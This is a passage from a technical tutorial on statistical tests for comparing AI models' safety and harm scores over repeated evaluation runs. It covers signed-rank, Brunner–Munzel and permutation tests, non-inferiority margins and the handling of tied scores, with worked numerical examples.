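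Rankings can be unstable for the same reason. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then resampled whole prompts to test whether the ranking held. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

More runs still help with the question about new prompts, up to a point. With N prompts and K runs, the variance of the average difference between two models is roughly

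V_prompts/N + V_answers/(NK),

where V_prompts measures how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt, and V_answers how much it varies when the models answer the same prompt again. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the second term is usually the larger one when there is a single run. On a coding test of 164 questions, two typical models needed a gap of 11 points for significance with one answer per question and no pairing. Comparing them question by question and averaging over several answers reduced this to between two and four points. Once the first term dominates, only more prompts will help.

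### The signed-rank test

To treat prompts as the sample, the evaluator averages each model's scores on each prompt over the runs and subtracts A's average from B's. This gives one difference per prompt, however many runs there were. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, from the same 1945 paper as the rank-sum test, ranks these differences by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the positive ones.

Suppose six prompts give differences of +4, +7, −2, +9, +12 and +5. The smallest in size is −2, so it gets rank 1, and the positive differences have ranks 2 to 6, which add up to 20. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs have the same probability. Only two patterns give a sum of 20 or more: the observed one and the one with six plus signs. The one-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and the two-sided p-value is 0.063.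 With n prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, so the test needs at least six prompts to reach significance at the 5% level. (Differences of zero need a special rule, which belongs with the treatment of ties.)

The test assumes that each difference is distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis. This holds if the two models' scores on a prompt are exchangeable, because B minus A then has the same distribution as A minus B. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that Hoeffding's theorem covers this case, with sign changes in place of reorderings.

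But equal averages do not guarantee symmetry. Suppose B scores one point lower than A on 45 prompts and nine points higher on the other five. The two averages are identical, but the signed-rank test favours B as the safer model, with a p-value below 0.0001. The five prompts on which B does worse get the highest ranks, but the ranks of the 45 small improvements add up to more.

An evaluator who cares about the average can use the same sign flips with the mean difference as the statistic. In this example the mean difference is zero, so the p-value is 1. Kübler and colleagues recommend this version for scores that are not simply right or wrong. In one of their simulations of a slightly degraded model, it gave a p-value of 0.007, while a test that only counted which model scored higher on each question gave 0.073. This version is also exact only under symmetry, but Ritzwoller and colleagues explain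 that tests of this kind are often approximately valid in large samples without symmetry.

The signed-rank test also needs differences that can be ordered by size, which is a problem for judge ratings. Suppose B is rated 3 and A is rated 1 in one pair, and B is rated 4 and A is rated 5 in another. The differences are +2 and −1, so the first ranks higher. If the evaluator had numbered the five levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, because the top level means something catastrophic, the second difference would be −6 and would rank higher. For this reason, Amro, Konietschke and Pauly (2018), in *Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data*, say that the test is not suitable for ordinal data, meaning ordered categories without meaningful gaps.

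An alternative test by Ullrich Munzel ranks all the scores from both models in one list and takes the difference between the two ranks on each prompt. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. Renumbering the score levels without changing their order doesn't affect the test, because the ranks stay the same. The usual p-value relies on a large sample. With few prompts, an evaluator can instead compute one by swapping the two models' labels within each pair and recalculating the statistic.

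All these tests treat the prompts as independent. If the evaluator wrote 200 prompts from 20 jailbreak templates, a model that is vulnerable to one template will probably fail on most of that template's prompts, so the template is the safer unit to permute. *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (2017) describes software for such data. The package's "exact" option draws 2,000 random permutations by default, so users who want every permutation have to set the number of draws to zero.

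### Shuffling within each prompt

If the question is about these particular prompts, permuting whole runs is valid, but with three runs per model the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. Shuffling the labels separately within each prompt allows smaller p-values. With three responses per model, each prompt has 20 possible label assignments, so two prompts have 20 × 20 = 400. If B's responses are all more harmful than A's on both prompts, the two-sided p-value is 2/400, or 0.005.

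Van Elteren's test, from 1960, extends the rank-sum test to this design. It ranks the responses to each prompt separately, then adds up B's rank sums with a weight for each prompt. For a prompt with m responses from A and n from B, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists two weights, 1/(mn) and 1/(m + n + 1). According to *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026), the second is the most powerful in large samples for a certain class of small differences, while the first can detect a consistent difference however the responses are divided between the models. If m and n are the same for every prompt, both weights give the same test as simply adding the rank sums. The weights matter when failed calls or judge errors leave some prompts with fewer scores.

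Van Elteren's test loses information when there are many prompts with few responses each, because it never compares responses to different prompts. In 1962, Hodges and Lehmann suggested subtracting each prompt's average score, taken over both models, from the scores of all responses to that prompt, and then ranking the adjusted scores in a single list. The evaluator still shuffles only within prompts. Because the subtraction uses the distances between scores, this method suits numerical scores better than ratings.

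Shuffling within prompts requires a stronger assumption than shuffling whole runs, because it treats the responses in a run as independent of each other, apart from what they share through the prompt. If the judge were stricter during one run, all 200 scores in that run would shift together, and the test would treat the shift as 200 separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling whole runs avoids this because it keeps the scores in each run together.

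### Seven ratings of the same three tasks

A small p-value can easily come from using the wrong unit, as a published result shows. The StatABench benchmark tests how well AI models do statistical analysis. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, wanted to check that their AI judge could tell a stronger model from a weaker one. They gave three open-ended tasks to two models of clearly different capacity, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rated the reports on seven dimensions, including structure, use of data and innovativeness. Zhu and colleagues averaged each dimension over the three tasks and applied the signed-rank test to the seven differences.

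Qwen3-235B was rated higher in all seven pairs, by 0.15 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Seven differences have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of signs, and only two, all plus and all minus, are this extreme. The p-value is therefore 2/128, or 0.016, which is the smallest possible with seven pairs and would be the same if every difference had been only 0.001.

This calculation assumes that if the models were equally good, each dimension would be equally likely to favour either one, independently of the others. But one judge rated the same six reports on every dimension, and a clear and complete report will probably get better marks on most of them. If the seven differences were normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, all seven would have the same sign 25% of the time, instead of the 1.6% expected if they were independent. If the correlation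 were perfect, all seven signs would always match, so the test would give p = 0.016 for any two models.

The tasks would be a better unit to permute. Averaging the seven ratings for each task leaves three differences, one per task, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value from three pairs is 2/8, or 0.25. Qwen3-235B may well be the better model, but this test adds little evidence that it is. Running all 30 of the benchmark's open-ended tasks would have given 30 differences, though still from a single judge.

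### Runs that copy each other

Permuting whole runs can also give misleading results if the runs are not independent draws. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice at temperature zero with identical commands. Of 25,282 answers, 331 changed between right and wrong, and 328 of those were on one mathematics benchmark. Four of the six benchmarks had no changes.

One of those four was MUSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, on which the model scored 38.49% both times. On a different type of graphics processor, it scored 39.02%. If reruns kept giving these scores, all five runs on the first type of processor would score below all five on the second, and the rank-sum test would give p = 0.0079 for a model compared with itself. The scores do differ, but only because of the hardware. To avoid this, the evaluator can run both models on the same setup, or vary the setup between runs in the same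 way for both.

Runs also become copies if the software reuses a random seed or returns cached answers (Sarkar switched caching off). Five runs of each model are then one draw repeated five times. If two models had the same distribution of run scores, every run of one would still outscore every run of the other whenever their single draws differed, so nearly every comparison would be a false positive. Researchers can detect this problem by checking whether the responses in different runs are identical word for word.

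### Services that change over time

Many evaluators access a model through an online service, and the provider can change the model or its filters without notice. If an evaluator runs A five times in March and B five times in April, any such change, or a change of judge, can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* quotes the statistician George Box's advice for experiments: "Block what you can and randomize what you cannot." A block is a short period in which the evaluator runs both models the same number of times, in random order, so slow changes in the service affect both models alike. The test then shuffles the model labels only within blocks. Because the order is random, the p-value is exact even if the service changes in the middle of a block.

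Blocks reduce the number of possible assignments. Six blocks with one run of each model allow 2⁶ = 64 assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.031. Five such blocks can't reach significance. Three blocks with two runs of each model allow 6³ = 216 assignments and a smallest p-value of 0.009. Both designs use six runs per model, so the larger blocks are better if the service is unlikely to change within an hour or two.

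### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding runs after a nonsignificant result, such as a p-value of 0.06, and testing again raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose an evaluator runs each model four times and tests, then adds a fifth run of each if the result isn't significant, and a sixth if it still isn't. Each of these two-sided rank-sum tests has a size below 5%, but if the models have the same distribution of scores, the chance that at least one of the three rejects is 6.6%. This chance rises with each further test and approaches 100% as the evaluator keeps adding runs.

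The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends justifying that number with a power analysis, or by adding runs until summary statistics such as the average stabilize. The second method is risky if a significance test follows, because the stopping point depends on the scores. This method is safe if the evaluator adds runs in batches with equal numbers from each model, decides when to stop without knowing which model produced which scores, and shuffles labels only within batches.

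An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can also divide the 5% between two planned tests. For example, they could stop after five runs per model if all of one model's scores are higher than all of the other's, which has a probability of 0.8% under the null hypothesis, and otherwise continue to eight runs per model and test at the 4.2% level. The overall chance of a false positive then stays at or below 5%.

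## What the test compares: equal distributions or equal chances of scoring worse

The rank-sum test is exact when the two models have identical distributions of run scores, but evaluators usually want to know which model tends to score worse. The distributions can differ even when neither model tends to score worse, for example when one gives steady scores and the other swings between very good and very bad runs. The false positive rate can then be far above 5%, and the standard fixes don't lower it with four or five runs per model.

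### The relative effect

The relative effect, θ, is the chance that a random run of B gets a higher harm score than a random run of A, with ties counted as half:

θ = P(A < B) + ½P(A = B).

A θ of ½ means neither model tends to score worse than the other, and a θ of 1 means every B run scores higher than every A run. This quantity is also called the AUC, stochastic superiority or the Mann–Whitney effect.

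With m runs of A and n of B, the natural estimate of θ is U/(mn), the fraction of all pairs of runs in which B scores higher, counting each tie as half. In the eight-run example from earlier, B scored higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the estimate is 0.94. This estimate is right on average for any number of runs and any two distributions. Each pair's expected contribution is P(A < B) + ½P(A = B), which is θ, so the average over all pairs also has expectation θ, even though pairs that share a run are not independent.

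*Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives an example with ties, in which one group scores 1, 3, 4, 4 and 7 and the other scores 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. If these are the runs of A and B, B's lowest run beats one A run and ties with another, which earns 1.5 points. B's other runs earn 3, 4, 5 and 5 points. The total is 18.5 out of 25, so the estimate of θ is 0.74. Some researchers prefer the odds, θ/(1 − θ), which Dobler and Pauly (2018) call the win ratio in *Bootstrap- and Permutation-Based Inference for the Mann-Whitney Effect*. Here the odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8.

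The value of θ depends on the length of the evaluation as well as on the models. Suppose the models' true averages differ by one point and each model's run scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Then θ is 0.76. With four times as many prompts, the standard deviation might fall to half a point, and θ would rise to 0.92 although neither model has changed. A large θ therefore means that B is reliably worse, but B may be only slightly worse. (θ also ignores how severe the worst runs are, and moves towards ½ when many scores sit at the floor of the scale.)

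Comparisons based on θ can also form a cycle. Oku gives three groups with scores (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The second group beats the first in five of nine pairs, the third beats the second in five, and the first beats the third in five. If three models had these scores, none would be the safest by this measure.

### Three null hypotheses

People describe the rank-sum test as a test of identical distributions, of θ = ½, or of equal medians. If two distributions are identical, θ is ½ and the medians are equal. The reverse holds only under extra assumptions, such as that B's distribution has the same shape as A's but is shifted up or down.

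A significant rank-sum test is not evidence of a difference in medians. Suppose A's run score is 10, 20 or 21 with equal probability, and B's is 19, 20 or 30. Both medians are 20, but B is higher in five of the nine equally likely pairs and ties in one, so θ is 5.5/9, or 0.61. With enough runs, the test would almost certainly reject. The medians can even differ in the opposite direction, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) warns. If A's possible scores are 10, 21 and 22 instead, A has the higher median (21 against 20), but θ is 5/9, so B still tends to score higher.

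If ties are impossible, θ is ½ exactly when the difference between a random B run and a random A run has a median of zero. But *The robusTest package* (2022) notes that the ordinary test is also not well calibrated for this hypothesis when the two distributions differ.

Distributions can also differ while θ is exactly ½, as when two bell curves have the same centre but different widths. This is the simplest case, and it is central to a dispute about what the test does.

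### The dispute over the null hypothesis

Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the test's null hypothesis is θ = ½, not identical distributions as textbooks usually state. He simulated two bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, and drew 1,000 observations from each. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimate of θ averaged 0.500. He argues that if the null hypothesis were identical distributions, the test statistic should not settle at its null value when the distributions are so different. He also cites David van Dantzig's 1951 theorem that, with enough data, the test is practically certain to reject whenever θ differs from ½, and that at small significance levels this is true of no other kind of difference.

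Ritzwoller and colleagues take the opposite view of the p-value. They hold that the permutation test is exact for identical distributions, but that any inference about θ from it is invalid. Grendár's own simulation supports them. The standard deviation of his estimates was 0.0155, but the ordinary test uses 0.0129, the value for identical distributions. At a nominal 5% level, the test would therefore reject in about 10% of such comparisons even though θ is ½. More data would not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

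The two positions are compatible, because van Dantzig's theorem is about which differences the test can find, and exactness is about when it limits false positives. Grendár accepts that the usual p-values don't fit his null hypothesis and derives new variance formulas for it.

For a safety comparison, θ = ½ is the more useful hypothesis. Two different AI models will hardly ever have identical distributions of scores, so rejecting the hypothesis of equal distributions is a weak finding. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, since they always do "in some decimal place", and wanted to know the direction instead. If an evaluator rejects equal distributions and concludes that B is more harmful, the test's exactness doesn't cover that claim about direction unless the two models' scores have similar spread.

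### Why unequal spread causes false positives

The problem lies in the variance of the estimate of θ. Define the placement of a B run as the fraction of A's distribution below it, and the placement of an A run as the fraction of B's distribution above it. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n,

where σ_A² is the variance of the placements of A's runs and σ_B² that of B's. If the distributions are identical and continuous, the placements spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each a variance of 1/12. The ordinary test in effect uses 1/12 for both.

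Suppose that A always scores close to 50, while B's scores range widely, half above A's and half below. The placement of a B run is then nearly always 0 or 1, so its variance is about 1/4, three times the assumed value. An A run always has about half of B's distribution above it, so its placement hardly varies. The true variance is therefore about 1/(4n) and depends only on the number of B runs.

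If the evaluator has many runs of A and few of B, the ordinary test assumes a variance of about 1/(12n), a third of the true value. At a nominal 5% level, it rejects about 26% of the time even though θ is ½. This is the highest possible rate in large samples, because at θ = ½ the variance can't exceed 1/4 divided by the smaller number of runs. With equal numbers of runs, the highest rate is about 11%. With many runs of B and few of A, the test overestimates the variance and almost never rejects.

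Permutation tests on the difference between two averages have a similar weakness. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that it disappears in large samples when the two groups are the same size. For the rank-sum test, equal group sizes only reduce it.

Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) measured these error rates by simulation in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*. The table gives some of their results for two bell curves with the same centre, one three times as wide as the other. All the tests have a nominal level of 5%. The ordinary test uses the normal approximation, and the other two are the repairs described below.

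| Observations, narrow group | Observations, wide group | Ordinary rank-sum test | Brunner–Munzel test (adjusted) | Studentised permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7.2% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 8.1% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 10 | 4.1% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 45 | 15 | 12.7% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 45 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 4.3% |

When one group's spread was five times the other's, the ordinary test's error rate reached 17.4% with 75 observations in the narrower group and 15 in the wider one. It fell to 0.4% when the group sizes were swapped. Scores on a five-point scale showed a similar pattern, with error rates from 1.2% to 12.1%.

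The smallest groups in these simulations had seven observations, but we can calculate the rates for fewer runs in the extreme case. Suppose again that A is steady and that each B run is equally likely to score above or below all of A's. With four runs of each model, the exact two-sided test rejects only if all four B runs score above all of A's or all four score below. The probability of this is 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%, compared with 2.9% for identical distributions.

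Unequal numbers of runs can make this worse. With eight runs of A and three of B, all three B runs land on the same side of all of A's 25% of the time, which gives a p-value of 2/165, or 0.012. With three runs of A and eight of B, the test rejects only 0.8% of the time. Running the cheaper model more often is therefore risky if the expensive model's scores vary more.

These errors can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose B's runs score higher than A's slightly less than half the time, so B tends to score lower. In nearly one comparison in eight, all three of B's runs will still score higher than A's, and the evaluator will report that B is significantly more harmful.

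Real models can differ this much in spread, as GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 did in the social engineering evaluation.

### The Brunner–Munzel test and its permutation version

In 2000, Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel proposed a test that estimates the two placement variances from the data instead of assuming that both are 1/12. It adapts the rank-sum test roughly as Welch's t-test adapts the ordinary t-test to allow for unequal variances.

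For each A run, count the B runs above it, with ties as half, and let s_A² be the sample variance of these m counts. For each B run, count the A runs below it, and let s_B² be the sample variance of these n counts. Then calculate

V_A = s_A²/(mn²), V_B = s_B²/(m²n),

BM = (θ̂ − ½)/√(V_A + V_B),

where θ̂ is the estimate U/(mn). The p-value comes from a t-distribution with

ν = (V_A + V_B)² / (V_A²/(m − 1) + V_B²/(n − 1))

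degrees of freedom. Oku offers a simple way to understand the variance. Imagine replacing one run with a fresh run of the same model, while all the others stay fixed, and note how much θ̂ would vary. Adding up this variance over all the runs gives V_A + V_B.

In the eight-run example, the counts are 4, 4, 4 and 3 for A's runs and 3, 4, 4 and 4 for B's. Both sets have a sample variance of 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.088. BM is therefore 0.4375/0.088, or 4.95, with six degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is 0.0026.

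If the two distributions are identical, the true probability of a BM at least this far from zero is 4/70, or 0.057. This equals the p-value from the exact rank-sum test and is about twenty times the p-value from the t-distribution. When the two models' scores barely overlap, the counts hardly vary, so the estimated standard error is much too small.

Studentising a statistic means dividing it by its estimated standard error. In the studentised permutation test, the evaluator takes the p-value from the permutation distribution of BM instead of the t-distribution, recalculating the standard error for every assignment. Neubert and Brunner published this version in 2007, and Chung and Romano gave a general theory of such tests in 2016.

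The test is exact when the two distributions are identical, because Hoeffding's theorem applies to any statistic. It is also approximately valid in large samples whenever θ = ½. Shuffling the labels turns both groups into samples from a mixture of the two distributions. The estimate of θ has a different variance under this mixture than in the real data, which is why the ordinary test fails. After division by the standard error, the statistic has nearly the same bell-shaped distribution in both cases, so the evaluator can compare its real value with the shuffled ones. Ritzwoller and colleagues add that the test keeps the rank-sum test's high efficiency relative to the t-test.

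In Oku's simulations with small groups, the Brunner–Munzel test tended to reject too often, while the permutation version either had this problem to a lesser degree or rejected too rarely. Oku recommends considering the permutation version when the smaller group has fewer than about ten observations. Grendár's software uses a studentised permutation test when the two groups have fewer than 20 observations in total.

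Nowak and colleagues prefer a t-test that uses Perme and Manevski's slightly different variance formula and fewer degrees of freedom. They found that it works very well with at least 15 observations per group and is somewhat conservative with fewer. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) present a newer alternative, the C² test, in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*. In their simulations it controlled false positives better than the Brunner–Munzel test, but according to Oku they advise against using it when either group has fewer than 15 observations.

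### Four or five runs per model

When all n B runs score above all m A runs, each A run has n B runs above it and each B run has m A runs below it. These counts don't vary, so the standard error is zero and BM is undefined. The usual fix substitutes a small positive variance. Nowak and colleagues use 1/(m²n²), and Oku gives 2/(m²n²). With four runs per model and six degrees of freedom, these variances give p-values of 0.0002 and 0.0013, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The exact test of identical distributions gives a p-value of 0.029.

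The permutation version is less sensitive to this choice, since it depends only on the order of the BM values, and both substitutes make complete separation the most extreme result. But studentising helps very little here. With four runs per model, both this test and the ordinary one reject at the 5% level only on complete separation. With five, the ordinary test rejects in eight of the 252 assignments, and the studentised test rejects in those eight and two more. In both cases, therefore, the studentised test can't have fewer false positives than the ordinary test.

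The Brunner–Munzel test with its t-distribution does no better. If complete separation counts as a rejection, the test rejects identical distributions 5.7% of the time with four runs per model and 7.9% of the time with five.

No other rank test can solve the problem. Suppose each model has n runs and each A run is paired with a different B run. If all the B runs score higher than all the A runs, then B is higher in every pair. The pairs are independent, so the probability that all the B runs score higher than all the A runs is at most θⁿ. The example with a steady A and an erratic B reaches this limit. At θ = ½, the probability of complete separation in one direction or the other can therefore be as high as 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is 12.5% for four runs, 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six.

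With fewer than six runs per model, any test that rejects on complete separation can therefore reject more than 5% of the time when θ = ½. With six, a test that rejects only on complete separation is valid for any two distributions. An evaluator with four or five runs per model has to assume that the models' scores have similar spread, which is hard to check with so few runs. Without that assumption, a significant result supports only the weaker claim that the two distributions differ.

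### How wide is a confidence interval for θ?

The simplest 95% confidence interval for θ is θ̂ plus or minus a multiple of the Brunner–Munzel standard error, with the multiple taken from the t-distribution. For the eight-run example, it runs from 0.72 to 1.15, although θ can't exceed 1. A common remedy is to calculate the interval for the log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert its ends back to θ, which gives 0.44 to 0.997. Only the first interval excludes ½, so with four runs per model the conclusion can depend on the formula.

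The estimate from Oku's ten scores is less extreme, at 0.74. The simple interval runs from 0.35 to 1.13, and the log-odds interval from 0.34 to 0.94. These five runs per model are therefore compatible with B scoring higher anywhere from about a third of the time to almost always.

The pairing argument works for complete separation, although neither formula does. If every B run scores higher than every A run, a 95% interval can exclude only values of θ for which θⁿ is below 0.025, so its upper end is 1 and its lower end depends on the number of runs.

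| Runs per model | Lower end of the interval after complete separation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.69 |

These limits hold for any two distributions. If the evaluator wants the same guarantee for other outcomes, the limits may be lower, but they can't be higher. Even perfect separation with ten runs per model can't establish that B scores worse more than 70% of the time.

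### Showing that a model is no less safe

A nonsignificant result does not show that two models are equally safe. The eight-run comparison was not significant, but its log-odds interval includes values of θ above 0.99. An evaluator who treats nonsignificance as evidence of safety would have a reason to do fewer runs, since small samples have little power.

A developer who wants to replace A with a new model B needs a non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is that B is worse than A by at least some margin, and the evaluator has to reject it to show that B is acceptable. For example, if the developer decides in advance that B is acceptable when θ is below 0.6, the null hypothesis is that θ is 0.6 or more. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects it if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval is below 0.6. Medical researchers use this method to compare treatments. *A Wild Bootstrap approach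 for the selection of biomarkers* quotes a group of pharmaceutical statisticians who agreed that such trials should present confidence intervals "in all cases".

B can rarely pass this test with only a few runs per model. The best possible result for B is that all its runs score lower than all of A's. The pairing argument then gives an upper limit for θ of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.63 with three runs per model and 0.53 with four. B can therefore never meet a margin of 0.6 with three runs, and can meet it with four only if B looks much safer than A.

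If the two models have the same distribution of scores, showing that θ is below 0.6 is much harder. By the normal approximation, the evaluator needs about 100 runs per model to have an 80% chance of showing this. With a looser margin of 0.7, about 26 runs per model are enough.

A margin on θ is also awkward because θ changes with the number of prompts. Setting the margin in points on the harm scale is often easier. To test whether B is less than five points worse than A, the evaluator subtracts five from each of B's scores and checks whether B is then significantly lower on the rank-sum test. Repeating this for every possible margin gives a confidence interval for the difference in points. The test is exact if the two distributions differ only by a shift. Grendár builds a similar interval from his own test, which doesn't need that assumption in large samples.

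With four runs per model, the interval extends from the smallest to the largest of the 16 differences between a B run and an A run. In the eight-run example, the interval is −2 to 18 points, with a median difference of 9 and a confidence level of 97%. B could be two points better than A or 18 points worse, so we can't conclude from the data that B meets a five-point margin. A longer list of prompts would narrow this interval even with the same number of runs, because each model's scores would vary less between runs.

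## Tied scores

Two runs often get the same score, even when the list of prompts is long. If each of 200 prompts has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful response, two runs will give the same number of harmful responses about 9% of the time. Eight runs form 28 pairs, so an evaluator should expect two or three tied pairs. Ties are more common with shorter lists, coarser ratings, and models that often score zero.

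The proof that the rank-sum test is exact assumed that no two scores tie. The test remains exact with ties if the evaluator recalculates the permutation distribution for the tied ranks. Ties then reduce the test's power but don't cause extra false positives. Extra false positives arise when software or analysts ignore the ties or use a poor approximation.

### The eight runs on a three-level scale

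When runs tie, each gets the average of the ranks the group occupies, called a midrank. Sills traces the practice to Wilcoxon's 1945 paper, in which the 12th and 13th smallest measurements were equal and both got rank 12.5.

In the earlier example, A's scores were 12, 15, 17 and 21, and B's were 19, 24, 26 and 30. Suppose the evaluator had recorded only three levels: 1 for scores below 20, 2 for scores from 20 to 28, and 3 for scores above 28. A's scores would then be 1, 1, 1 and 2, and B's would be 1, 2, 2 and 3.

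| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs of B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranks occupied | 1–4 | 5–7 | 8 |
| Midrank | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |

B's rank sum W is 2.5 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 22.5, down from 25. The eight midranks still add up to 36, so the average of W under the null hypothesis is still 18. The relation between W and U also holds if each tied pair counts as half. B is higher in ten of the 16 pairs, ties in five and is lower in one, which gives U = 12.5. The estimated relative effect θ falls from 0.94 to 0.78.

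There are still 70 ways to assign four of the eight runs to B, but they now produce only eight different values of W.

| W | 10 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 17 | 19 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 1 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

For example, W = 22.5 when B has one of the four runs at level 1, two of the three at level 2, and the single run at level 3, which can happen in 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 ways. One other assignment gives W = 26, so 13 of the 70 assignments give 22.5 or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 13/70, or 0.186, compared with 0.029 on the original scale. The two-sided p-value rises from 0.057 to 0.371.

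Published tables of the rank-sum test don't work here because they assume untied data. They have no entry for 22.5, and rounding doesn't give 13/70, since the tables list 12/70 for a W of 22 or more and 7/70 for 23 or more. Mann and Whitney's recursion fails for the same reason. It assumes that a highest run from B beats every A run, but a B run that ties for the top gets only half a point against each A run it ties with.

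A complete set of tables would also be impractical because the number of possible tie patterns grows quickly. Five observations can tie in 16 patterns, and eight can tie in 128. Sills lists the 16 patterns with their distributions for one pair of sample sizes.

### Why the p-value stays exact

We can treat the eight scores, without their labels, as a fixed collection of four 1s, three 2s and one 3. If the runs are exchangeable, each way of assigning four of them to B still has probability 1/70, so by the earlier proof, the false positive rate is at most 5% for this collection.

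The same holds for every other collection the evaluator might have seen, so it holds overall. Statisticians call this a conditional test because it treats the observed pattern of ties as given. Without conditioning, the evaluator would need to know the probability of each pattern, which depends on the unknown distribution of the scores.

The argument also covers other linear rank statistics. Hothorn and Hornik (2002), in *Exact Nonparametric Inference in R*, note that the classical recursions need a separate algorithm for each choice of rank scores and don't work for ties. A single algorithm is enough if we treat all these tests as permutation tests. For van der Waerden's test, the evaluator can insert the midranks into the usual formula, or average the rank scores the tied runs would have received without the tie. The two versions can give different p-values, but both are exact because neither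 uses the model labels to set the rank scores.

### The cost in power

On the original scale, the one-sided test at the 5% level rejected when W was 25 or 26, so its size was 2/70, or 2.9%. With the ties, it rejects only when W is 26, so its size is 1/70, or 1.4%.

Ties across the middle of the ranking matter much more than others. With four runs per model, if the runs in fourth and fifth place tie, two assignments share the highest possible W, because either of the tied runs can go to B. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 4/70, or 0.057, so this one tie prevents the test from ever rejecting at the 5% level. The table shows the smallest two-sided p-value when a group of tied runs is split as evenly as possible across the middle of the ranking.

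| Runs tied across the middle | 4 runs per model | 5 runs per model | 6 runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.079 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.571 | 0.159 | 0.043 |

Ties within one model do not change the p-value when the two models' scores do not overlap. For example, GPT-5.4 has three identical scores in the social engineering evaluation, and the p-value is still 0.10.

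Rounding also reduces the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose again that scores are bell-shaped, the models' true averages differ by two standard deviations, and each model has four runs. Without ties, the two-sided test detects the difference about 49% of the time. This falls to about 39% if scores are rounded to steps of half a standard deviation, and to about 30% with steps of a whole standard deviation. Steps this large are realistic, since each harmful response on a list of 20 prompts moves the score by five points.

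In large samples, the loss is smaller. For scores with a logistic distribution and small differences between the models, the rank-sum test keeps a fraction 1 − Σp³ of its efficiency, where the p's are the shares of observations at each level. Five equally common levels keep 96% and three keep 89%. A coarse scale therefore wastes little when there are hundreds of observations. (Finer judge ratings would produce fewer ties, if the judge can use them consistently.)

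### The tie-corrected normal approximation

Ties make W vary less under the null hypothesis. Its variance becomes

Var(W) = (mn/12) × [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))],

where t is the number of runs in each tied group, and a run without ties contributes nothing to the sum. In the three-level example, the groups of four and three contribute 60 and 24. Dividing their sum, 84, by 8 × 7 gives 1.5, so the variance is (16/12) × 7.5 = 10, compared with 12 for untied scores.

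The observed W of 22.5 is therefore 4.5/√10, or 1.42, standard deviations above the mean. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.077, or 0.103 with the usual continuity correction of half a point. The exact p-value is 0.186. The approximation uses the correct variance, but the distribution is concentrated on too few values for a smooth curve to fit it well. Twelve of the 70 assignments give exactly 22.5. The p-value should include all of them, but the approximation in effect includes only some.

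According to Sills, a classic textbook by W. J. Conover advises using the exact distribution when there are few or no ties and the normal approximation when there are many. With only a few runs, this advice is backwards, because more ties make the distribution less smooth and the normal approximation less accurate. The advice made more sense when analysts relied on printed tables.

In one medical example, the approximation changes the conclusion. *On Exact Rank Tests in R* (Hothorn, 2001) compares the blood pressure of 4 treated patients with that of 11 controls, with several tied readings. The exact one-sided p-value is 0.0542. The tie-corrected approximation gives 0.043, or 0.049 with the continuity correction, and both are significant at the 5% level.

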